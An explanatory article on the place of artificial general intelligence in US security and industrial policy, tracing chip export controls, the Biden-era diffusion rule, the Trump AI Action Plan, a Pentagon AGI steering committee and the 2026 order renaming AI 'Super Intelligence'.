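# Artificial general intelligence in US strategic debate, and the case for putting AI deployment first

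## What AGI, superintelligence and diffusion mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. It has no agreed definition, and people still dispute whether anyone could write one good enough for a law. Since about 2021 the term has spread from research laboratories into American arguments over security and industrial policy, mostly in connection with China. Some people in Washington think the United States must reach AGI first. Others think that national power comes from using AI throughout the economy, the government and the armed forces, and that pursuing AGI diverts money and attention from that work.

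The two camps share a vocabulary, which causes confusion. Supporting "AI diffusion" can mean wanting American factories to use more AI, wanting to sell more American chips abroad, or defending a Biden-era rule that limited such sales.

### Frontier models and compute

Today's AI systems are built around models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text, code, images and other data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Training adjusts a long list of numbers, called weights, that store what the model has learned. Anyone who copies the weights has, for most purposes, copied the model, which is why export rules mention weights alongside chips.

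A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and the time can be short. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, counted four major releases in 25 days at the end of 2025. xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each put out a new model, and each model briefly led the rankings until the next one appeared. (Their report is itself a sign of the times: language models drafted most of the text, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

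Compute means the chips and computing time used to train and run models. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount at once, and each query afterwards takes a little more, which adds up if a whole civil service uses the model all day. Both camps therefore want compute, though they would use it differently.

Compute is also the part of AI that customs officers can inspect. US export controls restrict sales to certain countries of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, physical goods that few companies know how to make. The Commerce Department has widened these controls since October 2022, "in fits and starts" according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for its clients. The controls aim to keep companies based in China from getting the compute they need for frontier models.

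### AGI, superintelligence and self-improvement

The best-known laboratory definition of AGI is in the 2018 charter of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2026 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles that focus less on a future AGI and more on the present, according to the German technology site Heise (*OpenAI redefines its mission*, 2026).

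The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and adds in the same sentence that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second condition is much stricter than OpenAI's definition. An autonomous system that did most paid work better than the people now doing it would meet OpenAI's definition, but it would not meet the Commission's if one good mathematician could still outperform it.

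Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every field. The Commission's definition of AGI already comes close to that, so readers of Washington documents cannot assume that "AGI" means something milder. Since September 2026, "Super Intelligence", or SI, has also been the executive branch's official name for what was called artificial intelligence. The "super intelligence (SI) chips" in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) are therefore AI chips, and the term does not imply that anyone has built a superintelligence.

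In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster, and so on. This idea makes the distance from AGI to superintelligence look short. Sarma and colleagues put the threshold at systems that can automate all or nearly all of AI research and development. Partial help doesn't meet that threshold, but it is already routine. Models write code, help to design experiments and generate training data for their successors. In February 2026 OpenAI described its GPT-5.3-Codex as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself".

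People who expect a race with a finish line often have this loop in mind. If it works as they expect, a country that entered it a few months early could pull further ahead each month until it held a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist or catch up. Others expect rivals to keep up by fast-following, which means copying a leader's advance soon after it appears, at lower cost.

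### Capability, use and general-purpose technologies

Years may pass between a model becoming able to do a job and the economy using it for that job. Sarma and colleagues divide this path into stages. First, a system with a given capability exists, probably inside the company that made it. Later, businesses and agencies build it into their products and routines. The effects on productivity, jobs or the military balance appear only after that. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are forecasting different stages.

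Economists call a technology general-purpose if it improves over time and finds a use in almost every industry. The effects of such technologies depend heavily on the later stages. Electricity is the standard example. Sarma and colleagues cite historical research showing that productivity gains across American manufacturing trailed the first adoption of electric power by two to four decades. They also give reasons to expect AI to move faster. Software can be distributed over the internet, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch.

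Both camps use the label "general purpose technology." *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the president from the Special Competitive Studies Project, calls AGI "the next general purpose technology" and urges the country to win it. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, founded the Project, a Washington policy group. People who put applications first use the label for AI as a whole, including the tools already on sale.

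### Three meanings of "diffusion"

Diffusion ordinarily means the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy, a government or a military, and it can happen entirely within one country. For example, a shipyard might use AI to plan its welding, or a benefits office might use it to sort claims.

Officials also use "diffusion" to mean the spread of American systems abroad, or more plainly, export. They hope that foreign companies that build on American chips and models will keep using American suppliers and standards. In the November 2026 announcement of its chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it was committed to "the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes". In this sense of diffusion, a large chip sale to an overseas data center counts as a success even if no American office or factory gets any use out of it.

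The Biden administration issued the "diffusion rule" in January 2025, in its last days in office. Despite its name, the rule limited exports. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, describes it as a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips and the weights of frontier models, with three tiers of countries. Eighteen allies, including Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, could buy chips with essentially no restriction. The bottom tier consisted of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and the rule kept them largely shut out.

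Most countries fell in between, and the Commerce Department set their allocations in "total processing performance", a measure of how much computing power a batch of chips supplies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* had a public dashboard showing how much of each country's allocation the department had licensed so far. A data center company that met strict security conditions could apply for a special authorization that exempted its chips from the host country's total.

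In the AI Diffusion Rule, "diffusion" meant export on conditions. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented the rule as a means to the "responsible diffusion of U.S. technology". The next administration focused mostly on the conditions. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that the government would not enforce the rule and criticized it for downgrading dozens of countries to "second-tier status". A new regulation formally repealed most of the rule 18 months later, on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

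An American official could oppose the diffusion rule because she favored diffusion in the export sense, yet have no view on whether American factories should use more AI.

### The institutions

Three parts of the executive branch come up repeatedly. The Pentagon, or US defense department, buys and uses AI for the armed forces. It can also give an order a "DX rating", which requires suppliers to fill that order ahead of others. The Commerce Department regulates trade in AI through its Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues export controls and licenses. The bureau does not always write the rules itself. According to its own announcement, the November 2026 chip rule was written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy. The White House science office, formally the Office of Science and Technology Policy, advises the president and coordinates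 technology policy among agencies. It contributed to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which set out federal policy on innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a 12-member congressional body created in 2000 to report on how trade and economic ties with China affect national security. It holds hearings and publishes recommendations, including 32 in 2024, but it has no enforcement power and Congress does not have to follow its advice.

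RAND is a nonprofit research organization that has worked on American defense questions since the 1940s. It has no single view of AGI. Sarma and colleagues, who work there, decline to endorse any forecast or scenario, while RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* argues that national security circles are preparing for the wrong contest. RAND initiated both projects itself, without a government commission, and paid for them from its own income and philanthropic gifts. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS, is a smaller Washington think tank focused on defense and foreign policy. Sarma and colleagues cite one of its papers, Richard Danzig's *Driving in the Dark* (2011), for the point that security officials routinely have to act before they know how a technology will develop.

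### Two framings and one budget

In the AGI framing, the country should plan around the arrival of AGI. This is usually described as a race with China in which the first to finish gains an advantage that the other cannot easily reverse. The Special Competitive Studies Project writes that with the right organization and money the United States can "secure dominance for the next century". Its models are the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and other crash programs in which the government picked a technical goal and paid whatever it took. The Commission used the same precedent in 2024, when it put a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI at the top of its list of recommendations.

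The application-focused framing treats AI as a set of tools whose value depends on how widely and how well people use them. In this view, the competition has no decisive finish line. RAND's paper contrasts a sprint to a single capability, which those in the sprint expect to end within a few years, with an "AI diffusion marathon", and suggests that the marathon is closer to how the competition will unfold. The theory behind this view draws most on the work of Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) summarizes his argument that technological leadership depends less on breakthrough inventions than on a country's ability to spread them through its economy and society.

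Few people hold either view exclusively. In its memo, the Special Competitive Studies Project also asks for money to help civilian departments adopt AI. The two camps could agree on a lot if the budget were unlimited, so their differences are easier to see when it is limited.

Suppose an official has $10 billion (an invented figure) and can fund only one of two proposals. The first would build a giant computing cluster, and the second would put existing AI tools into federal agencies and factories.

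If she accepts the AGI framing, she buys the cluster. More compute produces a more capable model, and on this view the next few years decide who gets to AGI first. Unlike a late start on office software, a late start on AGI may be permanent, particularly if AI takes over AI research and the leader's advantage compounds. AGI would also do the work of agencies and factories better than any tool she could buy them today. A Special Competitive Studies Project memo has already outlined an "AGI cluster" on a military base in the Washington region, with a general in charge and the president's AI adviser overseeing the work. According to the memo, the base would bring fast permits and military engineers, and the government would get ready access to AGI applications designed for national advantage.

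If she accepts the application-focused framing, she gives the money to the agencies and factories. What they lack is the ability to use AI, which a larger cluster does not supply. They have to clean up their records, get the software through security review, retrain staff and rewrite procedures that assume a person reads every form. This takes years, and they can't rush it once a rival has pulled ahead. Private companies are already spending heavily on frontier models, and competitors may copy whatever the leader achieves, so on this view her $10 billion would buy only a short lead at the frontier. An agency that has done the preparation can switch to better models as they become available, including AGI.

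## How AGI entered US security policy, 2017 to January 2025

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing such a race to China to that year. The consulting firm Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored article in The Atlantic. By 2019 the secretary of defense was citing China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military, though the worry at that point was about AI in general.

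Sam Altman brought AGI into the debate by warning American intelligence officials, from 2017, about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and saying that OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. The New Yorker reported this years later. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, drawing on that reporting, recounts that when officials asked Altman for his source, he answered "I've heard things". *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project, and that one official who looked into it concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

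### Compute, the 2021 commission and the people who joined the White House

The argument that did change policy was about computing power. In 2020 Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic published "scaling laws", formulas for how much a language model improves as its developers use more computing power. That summer Ben Buchanan, who later became a White House adviser on AI under President Biden, concluded in Foreign Affairs that Americans should worry about who had the most computing power, not who had the most data. If the formulas held, a government could roughly predict how good a rival's models would be from the chips the rival could get, and could hold those models back by cutting off the chips.

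The first Trump administration had already learned, partly from a failed attempt, how to cut Chinese companies off from foreign-made chips. In 2019 it barred sales of American technology to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei without a license. Suppliers got around this by arguing that goods shipped from outside the United States weren't American exports, according to an investigation by The Wire China (2025) based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. In 2020 the administration turned to an obscure provision called the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made anywhere if their production depends on American technology. This allowed Washington to stop a Taiwanese factory from selling such chips to a Chinese customer.

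The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up under Eric Schmidt, published a 750-page report in 2021. "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans", the commissioners wrote. They asked for more federal research money, a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Someone who thought AGI was fifty years away could have endorsed all of these requests, and the spending on military AI would suit the application-focused camp very well.

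Five people who had developed these ideas had joined the Biden administration by the end of 2021. Chris McGuire had led research at the commission. Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan had written reports on chip controls at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Jason Matheny led at the time. Matheny, at least, knew the AGI argument well, because he had earlier studied threats to humanity's survival at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

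### The October 2022 chip controls

Work on the controls began during the presidential transition. The team started with chipmaking equipment and later added AI chips. Biden told his staff to "use a scalpel" on the controls, but to "go for the jugular" in competing with China more broadly. He had approved the plan by early 2022. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, was about to begin full production of its H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. Talks with Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the equipment, were moving slowly, so the administration acted first and brought its allies in afterwards.

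The Commerce Department announced the rule on October 7, 2022. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* called it "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations". The rule required exporters to get a license to sell China high-performance AI chips or the tools to make them, and the department would deny applications by default. The foreign direct product rule extended the chip restrictions to sellers in other countries.

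Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had explained the thinking three weeks earlier in a speech that ChinaTalk reproduced in part. He said it was no longer enough for the United States to aim to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" in key technologies. In the technologies that others build on, including the most advanced chips, the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Officials described the danger as military, arguing that slowing Chinese AI would hinder the modernization of China's armed forces and that the chips could already be used for purposes such as nuclear weapons work and codebreaking.

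AGI was therefore not the public reason for the controls, although it may have come up in private. In 2022 Sullivan ran a planning exercise on how an AI arms race with China might unfold, according to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*. The scenarios ranged from trade wars to real wars and may have included the arrival of AGI. Planners are supposed to consider unlikely events, so the exercise doesn't show that anyone thought AGI was close.

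### ChatGPT and the argument for a race

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, less than two months after the rule, and members of Congress could now try the technology themselves. Until then, only a small group had held the unusual theory that compute would decide the balance of power.

According to Transformer, three ideas from AI research circles became popular in Washington over the next two years. They were that AGI would come soon ("short timelines"), that it would come suddenly ("fast takeoff"), and that whoever got there first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" and Amodei's essay proposing an "entente" of democracies were widely read and brought the argument to a larger audience.

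*The twilight of tech unilateralism*, by the political scientist Henry Farrell in Programmable Mutter, describes a "New Washington Consensus" that included two claims about the world at the time. One was that competition with China mattered above everything else, and the other was that America's big advantage was its control over the chips needed to train powerful AI. Farrell thinks the consensus was wrong, but he explains well why it persuaded people.

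Chip controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and once it has one, the United States loses both the sales and the leverage. If AGI is decades away, that long-term loss may well outweigh the benefit of delaying China by two or three years, but if AGI is five years away, the same delay could cover most of the race. A lead also matters more if AGI arrives suddenly, because a rival that is behind may not have the time to adjust that a gradual arrival would allow. And if the winner's AI can then improve itself, the lost leverage over chips hardly matters, because the winner will have something much better.

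Chips were the natural target because the other ingredients of AI are hard to withhold. Ideas spread through papers and through researchers who change jobs, and a thief can copy a model's weights. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works and finds that some treat chips much as arms controllers treat fissile material, the uranium or plutonium needed to build a bomb. An important difference, which Hatz also notes, is that a bomb is a weapon, while AI has uses throughout the economy. A country that withholds chips to prevent a superintelligence therefore also withholds them from hospitals.

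The conclusion depends heavily on when AGI arrives. Nathan Labenz, host of the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, raised this with Sullivan in the episode *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, recorded in mid-2025. Labenz expected the controls to limit China in the short term, but he would be much less sure if 2030 came without AGI, because by then China might have built the industry it lacked.

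By June 2023 the administration was considering expanding the controls, Axios (2023) reported, and it did so that October. The expansion banned the A800 and H800, two chips Nvidia had designed to fall just under the 2022 limits, and covered the overseas facilities of companies headquartered in China. According to one person familiar with the debate, the Commerce Department had wanted to let Nvidia keep selling a chip about as good as the A800, but the White House and three other agencies refused. In December 2024 the department extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly.

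Sullivan calls his approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a short list of technologies. He told Labenz that language models "made us think differently about what exactly is inside the yard". He did not say that AGI in particular had changed his mind.

### The October 2024 memorandum

Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024, three months before he left office. As Sullivan describes it, the memorandum was more about slow adoption of AI than about winning a race to AGI. He says America was ahead at the frontier, but its national security agencies were "behind the curve" in putting AI to use. The memorandum gave instructions to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, and the Treasury, Commerce and State departments.

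Buchanan also worked on it. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, he recalls a line in the introduction about a paradigm shift "within AI". Military and intelligence officials would tell him that of course they used AI and had funded it since the 1980s. He wanted to know how soon an analyst could use a new Google or Anthropic model on a classified network after its release.

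Sullivan worked on AI policy every day as national security adviser, but he concedes that he used AI tools far less then than he has since. He blames the government's slow culture and legal obstacles, especially around classified systems.

The two officials who have talked most about the memorandum describe it mainly in terms of applying AI. They saw no conflict between that focus and the chip controls. Buchanan thinks a lead in compute only "buys us time", and that the country gets "zero points" if it doesn't use that time.

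### The call for a "Manhattan Project-like program"

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which is outside the executive branch, did make AGI a stated goal. On November 19, 2024, it recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability", as quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

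The commission proposed that Congress give the executive branch broad authority and funding for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also proposed that the secretary of defense give a DX rating to items in the AI supply chain. Unlike the original Manhattan Project, which built its own laboratories and towns, this program would mostly have bought from companies that were already trying to build AGI.

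There was little further detail. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to be done through contracts with AI companies and that "we sort of left that to the executive branch". Asked what the project entailed, he said that AGI seemed to be where everyone was headed and that it was critical for the United States to move first.

That is not much evidence about China. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the report's broader judgment that the two countries were "neck and neck", with the leader "depending on the specific critical and emerging technology". China could be neck and neck with the United States in emerging technologies without having any AGI program, let alone a secret crash program that would call for an American one in response. If Altman's 2017 claim had been true, it would have supplied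 the missing premise.

In a January 2025 memo, the Special Competitive Studies Project named two Beijing institutes that openly aimed to achieve AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and complained that the United States had no named national program. Their existence is evidence that some Chinese scientists want to build AGI with official backing, but not that China is spending on anything like the scale of the Manhattan Project. The same memo put private AI investment in the United States in 2023 at almost nine times China's.

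### The diffusion rule

The administration's last big measure, the diffusion rule of January 2025, was also its broadest. In December 2024, Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024) had reported that the White House might cap AI chip sales to countries worldwide, with a particular focus on Southeast Asia and the Gulf. Officials feared that China was getting chips through third countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

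The rule's national allocations mattered most in the middle tier, between the close allies and the embargoed countries. A developer could still build an ordinary data center in a middle-tier country, but, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out, it could no longer safely plan a very large cluster there. This gave companies a reason to build in the United States instead.

Smuggling explains part of this design, but the limits on large clusters make more sense as an attempt to decide where companies could train the most powerful models. When the rule came out, Programmable Mutter wrote that it was meant to keep the most advanced AI away from China while letting most other countries keep some access to chips and AI. Sullivan has since said that he does not want leading training runs done in the Gulf, and that America should not come to depend on the Middle East for compute as it once did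 for oil. Both concerns are much more pressing if one large cluster could produce AGI, though neither requires a belief in AGI.

Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who worked on the rule, says that more American chips will leak to China if more are abroad, but that tighter restrictions leave more room for Chinese suppliers. Nvidia saw only the second problem and called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass".

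### How far AGI drove the Biden team

Buchanan answers that the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". He says the military uses that officials cited in 2022 were real and justified the controls before anyone considered very powerful AI. He is even firmer about the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories, which he calls "not an AGI-focused policy at all".

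Sullivan gives AGI more weight. He told Labenz that transformative AI within a couple of years was a "distinct possibility" and that he had taken it very seriously in office, though he did not think it inevitable even by 2030. He wants the United States to develop it first and thinks that denying China chips helps. But he says the "original impetus" for the controls was the simpler idea that a country shouldn't hand its main competitor an input for military advantage. He also says Washington can't sell chips for civilian use alone, because Chinese technology companies have deep ties to the military. In a Wire China interview published in March 2026, he said that even before ChatGPT his team was convinced that AI would transform "basically everything" and that compute was central to it.

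Outside writers tend to give AGI a more central role in US policy. Transformer reports that fear of China reaching AGI first partly drove the containment strategy. In an essay for The Wire China, the AI governance researchers Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write that the controls and the diffusion rule were "reportedly motivated in part" by the goal of an AGI lead. The two accounts are not independent, because Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the paper on which much of the Transformer article is based. Farrell relied on informal conversations with people in Washington, and he labels as "surmise" his view that self-improving AI was the most crucial part of the bet.

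Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, doubts the official rationale for a different reason. He calls the military justification for the controls "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". He thinks China's army will get the computing it needs regardless, and that the controls are really about ordinary commercial competition.

Buchanan and Sullivan are defending their own record, and their policy looks better if it was right whether or not AGI arrives. Buchanan also advises Anthropic, whose chief executive, Amodei, has called for tighter controls. Still, the timing supports their account of the 2022 rule. Buchanan had published his argument about compute two years earlier, and it assumed only that more chips would keep producing more capable AI, however far that improvement went. The AGI motive is more plausible for the measures after ChatGPT, especially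 the diffusion rule, which applied well beyond China's military and its suppliers. But even for those measures, the evidence that AGI was the deciding reason comes mostly from people who did not take part in the decisions.

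## Federal policy since 2025: adoption, exports and "Super Intelligence"

In July 2025, the White House released its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. The plan does not mention AGI or define an endpoint for the race. Its stated goal is to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*).

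*America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the main obstacle as slow adoption, especially in large, established organizations, rather than a shortage of good models. It proposes test sites where companies could try AI tools under relaxed rules. It also calls for giving every federal employee whose work could benefit access to a frontier language model and training in how to use it. To support data centers and chip factories, it recommends faster permits, the use of federal land, a stronger electricity grid and more electricians. It also proposes selling allies the American "stack", meaning chips, models and the software that runs on them. The White House's later summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mainly mentions the plan's call to remove "onerous regulations".

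Although the plan left out AGI, some of its measures were also useful for preparing for it. A data center used to answer questions for the Department of Veterans Affairs can also train a frontier model, and it needs the same permit for both uses. The plan also called for testing frontier models for specific dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, which anyone expecting AGI would want too. But it had no target date for AGI, no dedicated program, and nothing else resembling the Manhattan Project that the U.S.-China Commission had recommended eight months earlier.

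Two of the president's advisers were blunter than the plan. In August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks, who led White House AI policy, wrote on X that predictions of a rapid takeoff to AGI had been wrong. He argued that the leading companies' models had similar benchmark scores, whereas in a rapid takeoff the best model would have improved itself and left the others behind. Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had effectively disproved.

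Sacks was right that the models performed similarly, but that shows only that no company had pulled ahead by August 2025. A self-improvement loop can't put one company far ahead until models do much of the research, and in the summer of 2025 they did not. One disappointing release is weak evidence about the next five years. The advisers' view also suited their trade policy, because selling American chips to foreign data centers looks less risky if the AI race has no finish line nearby.

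### Exports, and chips for China

Two months before the plan came out, the administration had announced the end of Biden's diffusion rule, which set national caps. The July 2025 order reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) instead set up a program in which groups of companies propose bundles of chips, data center equipment, models, security and applications for sale abroad, and the government helps with financing and diplomacy. A country that buys the whole bundle will probably buy the next one too, since changing suppliers would mean rebuilding everything at once.

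The administration changed its policy on chip exports to China several times. In April 2025 it required a license for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's limits, which stopped sales. In July it said it would let sales resume, and in August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such chips in China. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25%. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that it would review applications for chips of that class case by case instead of presuming denial. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

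Supporters of these sales argue that if Chinese developers can buy Nvidia's chips, they will keep writing software for them, and Huawei will lose the customers it needs to catch up. Opponents reply that China will buy the chips and build up Huawei anyway. As with Biden's controls, the answer depends largely on how soon one expects AGI.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department formally repealed most of the diffusion rule. It also issued a rule targeting remote access, an indirect route in which a company uses chips in someone else's data center over the internet. Direct sales had become easier in January.

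Chip smuggling had meanwhile become a scandal. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in the first week of December, House and Senate committees questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until mid-November, about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was due before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17.

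### The Pentagon's AGI committee

Some members of Congress still wanted the government to plan specifically for AGI. On July 31, 2025, eight days after the Action Plan, Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. The bill, *S. 2604* (2025), defines AGI as AI systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems built for specific tasks. This definition is close to the term's ordinary meaning and much less demanding than the U.S.-China Commission's. The word "potential" makes it broader still, because a system could qualify before anyone had seen it match a person at any task.

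Congress included a version of the committee in the annual defense authorization law, enacted on December 18, 2025. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) described the panel by its original purpose, but negotiators had renamed it the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" and broadened its work (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, 2025). Rounds wanted an assessment of adversaries' progress "towards the goal of achieving an artificial general intelligence", while the law requires one of their uses of AI in general, "including any pursuit or development" of AGI. Rounds's bill suggested loans, loan guarantees and purchase commitments to pay for adopting AGI, but the law requires only an account of "broad resource requirements". The law also requires the committee to examine how commanders would keep control of their operations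 and how people could override the software.

The law also dropped the definition of AGI. The committee must write a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", and must decide for itself what that means. (The law does define "innovation ecosystem".)

The deadlines survived from the bill:

- The Pentagon had to establish the committee by April 1, 2026.
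- The deputy secretary of defense must send Congress a report by January 31, 2027, and make the unclassified part public.
- The committee's mandate ends on December 31, 2027.

The committee's members are busy senior officials, including the deputy secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the second-ranking officers of the armed services. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the law gives the committee no staff or budget of its own. It has to meet only once every three months, so it might meet three or four times before its report is due. They worry that the members will hand the work to subordinates, who will write something that satisfies Congress and leave the harder disagreements for later.

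Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to stress the committee's importance for competition with China and to ask for a staff briefing within 60 days. He published the letter in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). As of June 30, according to Basumallik and colleagues, there was no public sign that the committee existed. The law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce it, so it may have been meeting quietly, but a crash program for AGI would be hard to miss.

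AGI came up again in the next year's defense bill. A draft amendment dated June 16, 2026, submitted by a House member, would have had the Pentagon's chief AI office run an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to study what AGI would mean for national security (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The House Rules Committee decides which amendments the full House may vote on, so a submission shows little more than one member's interest. The Senate committee's bill focused more on weapons and everyday military use. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the bill emphasized human judgment and responsibility while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous weapons.

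### What the Pentagon and the Energy Department did instead

Hegseth had set out his own priorities before the committee was due to be formed. In his AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026, he wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend, so it is striking that a defense secretary would accept imperfect alignment to move faster. He also set a goal of getting the newest commercial models to military users within 30 days of public release. When he worked for Biden, Ben Buchanan had been asking the same agencies how long that took.

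The strategy covers fighting, intelligence and office work. According to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, the office work part includes department-wide access to frontier models such as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Hegseth told senators that the advantage would come from "integrating it at every potential echelon" and doing so better than any adversary.

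Hegseth's framing is application-focused, since he talks about staying ahead in using AI rather than in building it. But he is less patient than most people in that camp, who tend to stress the years of dull preparation an organization needs before it benefits from a new tool. Congress's schedule is closer to theirs. The defense law that created the steering committee also requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models, but gives it until June 2027 to write the method and until January 2028 to apply it to major systems. In June 2026, Trump gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so that they could adopt the most advanced models quickly. Basumallik and colleagues say it is unclear how the assessment and buying efforts fit together.

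The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is harder to classify, because its language suggests the kind of project the U.S.-China Commission wanted, but its tasks do not. The November 2025 order that created it, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), begins with a "race for global technology dominance" in AI and compares the effort to the Manhattan Project.

The work is applied science. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research*, the Energy Department had to find government computers that could support the mission, including the national laboratories' supercomputers, and it had 120 days to catalog datasets that researchers could use with AI. The administration hoped for faster progress on materials, semiconductors, quantum technology and energy. One project that later won funding uses several AI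 agents to study what lies underground. The department would presumably use AGI for these tasks if it arrived, but none of them has to wait for it.

### The order of September 29, 2026

Trump has objected to the name "artificial intelligence" since the launch of the Action Plan in July 2025, when he said, "I don't like anything that's artificial". His objection had nothing to do with AGI. In December he suggested "supreme intelligence". In September 2026 he polled his Truth Social followers on alternatives. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". Trump announced the new name to the United Nations General Assembly on September 22.

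A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order directs the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. Agencies also must not "acknowledge" the old terms where the order applies. The stated reason is that today's frontier systems do far more than people imagined when the old name came into use. Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the order as an attempt to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development".

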